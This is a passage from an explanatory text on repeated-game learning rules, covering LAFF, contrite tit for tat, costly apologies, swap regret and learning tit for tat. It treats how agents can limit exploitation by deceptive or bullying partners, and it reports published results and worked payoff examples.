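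The cheats in this model keep cheating however long the punishment is. With *k* rounds of punishment after each betrayal, cheating averages (5 + *k*)/(*k* + 1) points per round, which is 2.33 if *k* is two, compared with 3 for cooperating. Two rounds are therefore enough to deter a partner who cares about its long-run score. The agent needs longer punishments mainly for partners who don't respond to incentives, or who gain more from a betrayal than the usual payoffs allow.

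### Telling accidents from attacks

If the agent could tell accidents from deliberate betrayals, it could forgive the first and punish the second. In *Predictability Trust for Wireless Sensor Networks* (2012), Chae, DiPippo and Sun note that radio links are unreliable, so even a well-behaved device sometimes fails to deliver a message. A network therefore needs a redemption scheme, a way for a device to recover lost trust, or honest devices would gradually lose the network's trust. In *Trust management for defending on-off attacks* (2015), they describe how an attacker can abuse redemption by disguising its misbehaviour as temporary errors, which gives it more opportunities to attack. They argue that earlier schemes couldn't distinguish such misbehaviour from real errors. Their own scheme is designed to do so, and they report advantages for it in simulations of a wireless sensor network.

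In *A Robust Trust Establishment Scheme for Wireless Sensor Networks*, Ishmanov, Kim and Nam (2015) calculate trust from how badly and how regularly a device has misbehaved. The weight of misbehaviour is the highest failure rate in any recent period, with rates from older periods scaled down. The frequency is the share of recent periods in which the failure rate exceeded a threshold. If the weight is greater than the frequency, trust is 1 minus the weight. Otherwise, it is an average of 1 minus the weight and 1 minus the frequency.

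A device that drops a tenth of its messages in every period has a weight of only 0.1, which by itself would give it a trust score of 0.9. But its frequency is 1, so if both measures count equally, its score falls to 0.45. This helps detect attackers who do a little damage all the time, but it also penalises an honest device with a bad connection. A threshold of at least 10 per cent would prevent that, but it would also let an attacker drop a tenth of its messages without affecting its score. Ishmanov and colleagues report better detection of on-off attacks than earlier methods, but also more false alarms. They suggest adjusting the level of trust that a device must keep to suit each network.

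No threshold can fully solve the problem, because a cheat can defect exactly as often as an honest partner fails. The agent can still keep the cheat's gains small by setting the threshold close to the real accident rate and limiting its own loss from each failure.

Contrite tit for tat is a variation on tit for tat in which a player's choice depends on both players' standing. Both begin in good standing. A player loses good standing by defecting against a partner who has it, and regains it by cooperating. Defecting against a partner in bad standing doesn't affect the defector's own standing. A contrite player defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is not.

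| Round | First player | Second player | Who is in bad standing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects by accident | Cooperates | First player |
| 2 | Cooperates, accepting the punishment | Defects | Nobody |
| 3 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Nobody |

Each player gets 5 points from the first two rounds instead of 6, and cooperation resumes at once. Two ordinary tit for tat players would have kept retaliating in turn.

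Standing doesn't show whthe partner intended to defect. A cheat can defect on purpose, accept its punishment and return to good standing a round later, at a loss of 1 point compared with steady cooperation. The partner's acceptance of retaliation distinguishes an accident from an attack, and a partner who accepts it every time gains nothing by defecting. As with tit for tat, this protection fails if the stakes vary, since the partner can defect in a round worth 50 points and take its punishment in a round worth 5.

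Contrition also requires both players to agree about what happened, so contrite tit for tat repairs mistakes in carrying out a move but not mistakes in observing one. Suppose the first player cooperates but the second sees a defection. The second player retaliates, believing this is justified, and the first regards it as an unprovoked attack. The two then take turns punishing each other, as two tit for tat players would.

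### Apologies that cost something

A partner who has genuinely changed may not want to sit through a long probation, which also hurts the agent. Over seven rounds of mutual defection, each scores 14 points less than if both had cooperated. The partner could instead back its apology with a payment or sacrifice that makes sense only if it intends to cooperate afterwards. A verbal apology alone doesn't help, because a pretender can make one just as easily.

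Suppose trust returns as soon as the partner apologises, and each round is followed by another with probability 0.9. A genuine switcher then earns 3 points a round instead of 1 for an expected ten rounds, so restored trust is worth 20 points to it. A pretender who plans to defect at once earns 5 points instead of 1 in a single round, after which the agent stops cooperating, so restored trust is worth 4 points to it. If apologising requires giving up more than 4 points but less than 20, a genuine switcher gains by apologising and the pretender loses.

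A patient pretender will pay more. If it cooperates for *m* rounds before defecting, its expected gain is

20 − 16 × 0.9^*m*

This comes to 9.5 points after four rounds of cooperation and 10.6 after five. If a pretender must give up 10 points to apologize, it comes out ahead only by cooperating for at least five rounds before it betrays the agent again. By then the agent has gained 10 points from mutual cooperation, and it loses 1 in the betrayal. If the agent also received the 10 points given up in the apology, it is 19 points better off than if it had refused to forgive. The apology leaves a pretender worse off if it betrays the agent sooner, but it doesn't prove that the partner is sincere.

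The method works only if the interaction is likely to continue for a long time. If the chance of another round is 0.6, restored trust is worth 5 points to a genuine switcher and 4 to a pretender, so the apology must require giving up an amount within that narrow range. If the chance is below one half, trust is worth more to the pretender than to the genuine switcher, and any apology that deters the pretender also deters the genuine switcher. A pretender will also apologize if it expects a very valuable chance to betray later, as Sobel's enemy told truths against its own interest to prepare for a profitable lie. The agent can choose a sensible size for the apology only if it knows roughly how much the partner could take next, which is easier if the agent has capped that amount.

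The size of the apology payment also has to suit partners who make mistakes. At 10 points per apology, a partner who errs in 1 per cent of rounds pays an average of 0.1 of the 2 points it gains per round from cooperation. A partner who errs in 10 per cent of rounds pays 1 point, half the gain. The net loss is smaller when both sides err equally often, because their payments to each other roughly cancel out.

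An agent that receives the payments has a reason to complain about offences that never happened. Requiring the partner to destroy the money or give it to someone else removes this incentive, but wastes the payment or leaves the injured agent without compensation. A partner whose cooperative move looked like a defection may also refuse to apologise, because it thinks the agent owes the apology.

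## Learning rules that leave little to gain from deception

An agent can also protect itself by learning in a way that makes manipulation unprofitable, so a sensible partner has no reason to try it. The rules in this section limit how much the partner can gain, whereas budgets, caps and slow forgiveness limit how much the agent loses.

### Safe but exploitable

DiGiovanni and Tewari call an agent non-exploitable if no partner can profit by treating it unfairly. They define fairness by the egalitarian split, which maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their minimax values. Suppose a partner settles on a strategy that keeps the agent from earning close to its fair share, however well the agent plays. If the agent is non-exploitable, the partner's long-run average earnings won't exceed the partner's own fair share.

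The game of chicken illustrates the difference from being epsilon-safe. In DiGiovanni and Tewari's version, each driver gets 0.5 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.25 and the other gets 1. An agent can guarantee itself 0.25 by always swerving. The fair split is to take turns swerving, which gives each driver an average of 0.625.

Now suppose the partner is a bully who always drives straight on. If the agent gives in, it gets its minimax value of 0.25, but the bully gets 1. If the agent instead keeps to the fair arrangement and swerves in only half the rounds, the bully averages 0.5, less than it would have earned by taking turns. The agent then averages only 0.125, so to deter the bully it has to be willing to earn less than it could have guaranteed itself.

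### How LAFF works

DiGiovanni and Tewari's algorithm, LAFF (Lead and Follow Fairly), switches between four strategies, which they call experts:

- The Follower learns a best response to the partner by Q-learning. If its average falls clearly below the fair share, it switches to enforcing the fair split.
- The Bully Leader insists on the most profitable deal it can enforce.
- The Egalitarian Leader plays its part in the fair split and punishes deviations for just long enough to make them unprofitable.
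- The Safe expert plays the minimax strategy. If the partner earns more than its fair share, it switches to enforcing the fair split for the rest of the game.

LAFF starts with the experts that could earn the most and moves on when the average payoff falls short of a target. It allows for bad luck with a margin that shrinks as evidence accumulates.

| Order | Expert | Target | Target in chicken |
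|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follower | Best enforceable deal | 1 |
| 2 | Bully Leader | Best enforceable deal | 1 |
| 3 | Follower | Fair share | 0.625 |
| 4 | Egalitarian Leader | Fair share | 0.625 |
| 5 | Follower | Minimax value | 0.25 |
| 6 | Safe | None | None |

Suppose the partner in chicken copies the agent's last move. The Follower can average 0.625 by alternating, which is below the first target. LAFF then switches to the Bully Leader, which drives straight. The partner copies it, and both get 0. When LAFF returns to the Follower, the target is 0.625, which the Follower can meet, so LAFF keeps using it. Against a bully, the Follower begins enforcing the fair split once it has learned that it can earn only 0.25.

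DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that LAFF's average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero against three classes of partner. For a partner with a fixed strategy and limited memory, the shortfall is measured from the best response, and for an unpredictable adversary, from the minimax value. For a learner, it is measured from the best enforceable deal if the learner accepts anything, or from the fair share if the learner insists on fairness. The upper limit on the shortfall shrinks roughly with the cube root of the game's length, so it is about ten times smaller in a game 1,000 times longer. If a partner tries to exploit LAFF, the partner's average shortfall from any target above its fair share doesn't shrink as the game gets longer.

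These guarantees hold with high probability under several assumptions. Both players must know each other's payoffs, and the agent must be able to enforce a fair split. A partner with a fixed strategy must take every action at least occasionally, which excludes one that always drives straight. The guarantee against adversaries excludes those who would earn more than their fair share while the agent plays safe, since LAFF has to punish them. The proof of non-exploitability covers only partners with fixed strategies and limited memory, so it doesn't rule out profit from more elaborate deception.

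### Why good performance can reward bullies

Jacob Crandall's algorithm S++ also switches between leading and following, and it did well in an earlier tournament of repeated games. In *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, Crandall (2014) proposed judging such algorithms by disappointment, the difference between what the agent earned and what it would have earned by following its best expert from the start, given how the partner would have reacted. By this measure, always defecting against tit for tat is a failure, although it leaves no regret. Crandall also shows that no algorithm can guarantee that it will avoid disappointment with an unknown partner.

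Disappointment is measured with the partner's behavior held fixed. Once a bully has committed itself, giving in is the agent's best reply, so it causes no disappointment. But if developers know that an agent gives in, they have a reason to deploy bullies against it.

DiGiovanni and Tewari tested LAFF, S++ and six other algorithms in 11 games of 200,000 rounds each, with 50 trials of each pairing. The table shows scores averaged over the two player positions, with payoffs between 0 and 1.

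| Agent's algorithm | Bully's score against it | Agent's score against Bully | Average score against its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| S++ | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| LAFF | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

A developer whose program faces S++ gains about 0.06 by switching from S++ to Bully, while one whose program faces LAFF loses about 0.15 by switching from LAFF to Bully. This loss discourages developers from using Bully, but when one does so anyway, LAFF scores 0.11 less against it than S++ would.

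LAFF was the best reply to itself among the eight algorithms. It also took over a simulated population in which successful algorithms spread. But in three of the games it steadily lost points to a Q-learner and to a forgiving version of tit for tat. DiGiovanni and Tewari suggest that the thresholds for switching experts were hard to set.

LAFF isn't always fair to others either. When it played first against Q-learning, it scored 0.90 to the Q-learner's 0.66, because LAFF tries bullying before it settles for a fair split.

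### Swap regret

An agent can also remove the profit from deception by keeping its swap regret low, which doesn't require knowing its partner's payoffs. Ordinary regret compares the agent's play with a single action used throughout the game. Swap regret groups the rounds by the action the agent took, then measures how much more the agent would have earned by replacing each action with the best alternative for that group.

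The invented three-action game from the bait-and-switch section, with 100 baits followed by 100 takes, shows the difference. The table groups the rounds by the agent's action and shows what each action would have earned in each group.

| What the agent did | Partner's moves | Relying | Staying neutral | Guarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relied, 110 rounds | 100 baits, 10 takes | 0 | 0 | −90 |
| Stayed neutral, 90 rounds | 90 takes | −90 | 0 | 90 |
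| Total | | −90 | 0 | 0 |

No single action would have beaten the agent's total of 0, so its ordinary regret is 0. But guarding instead of staying neutral would have earned it 90 points in the second group, so its swap regret is 90.

A no-swap-regret learner drives this kind of regret per round towards zero. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains that such a learner keeps a separate record for each action it plays. When it becomes neutral, it starts collecting new evidence about neutral rounds. After a few takes, that evidence favours guarding, and the old baits no longer keep the learner from doing so.

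The standard construction runs a separate no-regret learner for each action. In each round, the agent picks one learner at random and plays the action that learner selects. The agent sets the probabilities so that its chance of picking each learner equals its chance of playing that learner's action. Suppose there are two actions, A and B. A's learner selects A with probability 0.8, and B's learner selects A with probability 0.4. If the agent picks A's learner with probability ⅔, it plays A with probability ⅔ × 0.8 + ⅓ × 0.4 = ⅔, so the two probabilities match.

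### Why deception stops paying

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that a partner can't average noticeably more than its Stackelberg value against a no-swap-regret learner in a long game. The argument has three steps:

1. Take all the rounds in which the agent played a particular action, and work out how often the partner made each move in them.
2. Because the agent has almost no swap regret, its action was close to the best reply to that mixture of moves.
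3. The partner could therefore have announced the same mixture openly and drawn the same reply. Its average in those rounds is at most about its Stackelberg value.

The same is true for every action the agent played, and so for the whole game. In the example, an agent with no swap regret would stay neutral only if the partner chose to take in at most half of those rounds. The partner would then average at most 1.5 points, no more than it would get by honest play.

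If the agent has only two actions, ordinary no-regret learning is enough. The gain from swapping both actions is the sum of the gains from always playing one and always playing the other, and neither can be large.

With more actions, the agent needs the stricter rule. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that if a learner doesn't keep its swap regret low, a partner can beat the partner's own Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in some game. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) concludes that a no-regret rule is impossible to manipulate exactly when it is a no-swap-regret rule. It also reports that no other learning rule does better against every possible partner.

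This equivalence applies to ordinary repeated games with one learner. Hartline notes that games with private information or several moves in sequence, such as poker, require stricter conditions.

Protecting several learners from the same partner is also harder than protecting one. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sellers whose pricing programs face the owner of an online marketplace. Even if every program has no swap regret, the owner may gain by changing behaviour over time. Collina and colleagues construct programs that together prevent this without sharing random numbers. But in every round the programs must compute a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no seller gains by deviating alone. The researchers prove that no efficient method can avoid this difficulty in general, unless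 computing such equilibria is much easier than computer scientists believe.

Even with one learner, the protection can take a long time to become useful. Hartline's bounds imply that an agent with ten actions may need ten times as many rounds to bring swap regret as low as ordinary regret. A tiny remaining regret can also benefit the partner a lot. Suppose one of the agent's actions earns 1 point for only the partner, and the other earns 0.01 points for only the agent. The partner also has a move that gives both players 0 whatever the agent does, and the partner's Stackelberg value is 0. If the agent's regret is 0.001 points a round, the partner can average up to 0.1 points a round.

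### A limit that can still be unfair

The Stackelberg value limits what a partner gains by deception, but it may be very favourable to the partner. In DiGiovanni and Tewari's game of chicken, it is 1, the bully's payoff. A no-swap-regret learner swerves, because that is its best reply to the bully, and gets 0.25. Deng and colleagues show that a partner can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, if none of the learner's actions is redundant.

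An agent might instead try to get a better outcome by leading, but to choose what to commit to, it needs to know something about its partner's payoffs. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) cites a result that in some cases no equilibrium gives a learner its expected Stackelberg value against a range of rational opponents.

No-swap-regret learning also prevents cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting would have earned the agent more in every round where it cooperated, so it must almost always defect, even against tit for tat. Hartline regards this as an advantage when the players are competing sellers. He reports experiments in which Q-learners that remembered the last round developed a pattern like tit for tat and kept prices high. To protect consumers, he and his colleagues propose that regulators check pricing programs for low swap regret, which regulators can estimate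 from sales data without seeing the code.

Measures that account for the partner's reactions could preserve cooperation, but they are harder to use. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) points out that a different move in the first round can change what the partner does much later, even if each player remembers only a few rounds. Definitions that cover only a fixed number of future rounds miss these effects.

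### When developers choose the algorithms

When developers expect others to adapt to their choice of learning algorithm, that choice is itself a move in a game, which Clifton and Riché (2020) call a learning game in *Towards cooperation in learning games*. Each developer submits a learning algorithm, and the developer's payoff is what that algorithm earns over time. A pair of algorithms is a learning equilibrium if neither developer can do better by changing only its own algorithm.

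Such an equilibrium can be unfair. In DiGiovanni and Tewari's tests, two copies of LAFF were in equilibrium, but so were Bully and Q-learning, which scored 0.91 and 0.63 when Bully played first. If both developers had chosen Bully, they would have scored only 0.48 and 0.44. Clifton and Riché therefore look for an equilibrium that also maximises a welfare function, a measure of how good the outcome is for both sides. The simplest such function adds the two players' payoffs.

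Learning tit for tat is an algorithm that punishes a partner that doesn't appear to be learning to cooperate. It trains one strategy to maximise the joint payoff and another to minimise the partner's payoff. It also keeps two models of the partner, one that assumes the partner is learning to cooperate and one that allows any behaviour. After each episode of 20 rounds, it compares how well the two models fit the partner's moves. If the cooperative model fits clearly worse, it punishes the partner for one episode. It announces the punishment so that a partner running the same algorithm doesn't treat it as a new defection and retaliate.

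Clifton and Riché tested this in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. They also built an exploiter that simulates the agent's test and behaves selfishly whenever it expects to pass. The table shows average payoffs over 4,000 rounds, with the agent's payoff first. The setting is the share of resampled comparisons that must point to defection before the agent punishes. The exploiter assumes the agent's setting is 0.95.

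| Agent's setting | Against a copy with the same setting | Against the exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (quick to punish) | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.91, −1.81 |
| 0.75 | −1.13, −1.10 | −1.21, −1.35 |
| 0.95 (slow to punish) | −1.11, −1.11 | −1.41, −0.98 |

The strict agent left the exploiter much worse off but lost points to needless punishment when it played a copy of itself. The lenient agent cooperated better with its copy but lost more to the exploiter. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, since the standard errors were as high as 0.1. In longer games, all the settings led to mutual cooperation, even with exploiters. Learning tit for tat also punished an ordinary selfish learner, though this kept its own payoffs low.

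Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2019) prove a similar result for a narrower class, repeated symmetric games. In *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, they show that an algorithm that comes to behave like tit for tat is a learning equilibrium in these games.

### What deterrence requires

LAFF and learning tit for tat deter only partners who know how the agent will respond or can work it out. A developer who expects every agent to give in may still deploy a bully, and both sides then lose points until somebody changes the program. Publishing the rule would help, but it would also let an exploiter simulate the agent's tests, as Clifton and Riché's exploiter did. The limit on what a partner can gain from a no-swap-regret learner holds whether or not the partner knows about it, though a partner who doesn't know may waste time trying to exceed it.

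Developers must also agree on what is fair. Suppose two players get 1 point each without a deal. They can choose a deal that gives one player 10 points and the other 2, or a deal that gives them 5 each. An agent that maximises the total insists on the first deal, while one that maximises the smaller payoff insists on the second. Each treats the other's choice as a defection, and they may end up with 1 point each. DiGiovanni and Tewari acknowledge that a fixed standard of fairness can prevent cooperation with agents that follow a different reasonable standard.

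Even a shared standard gives players a reason to misrepresent their payoffs. If both developers agree to maximise the total, the player who would get 2 points from the first deal could pretend that the second is worth 8 to it. The second deal would then appear to total 13 points, compared with 12 for the first. Clifton and Riché assume that the agents know each other's payoffs, and they name this incentive as a problem for future work.

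Losing payoff does not deter a partner who wants to do harm. DiGiovanni and Tewari's definition counts only the partner's own payoff, so an agent can meet the definition while a spiteful partner does serious damage. In chicken, a spiteful driver who always goes straight would be pleased if the agent insisted on the fair split, because this cuts the agent's average payoff from 0.25 to 0.125. An agent that may meet such partners also needs a limit on how much payoff it will give up to punish them. A no-swap-regret learner doesn't have this problem, since its long-run average payoff is at least about its minimax value whatever its partner does.
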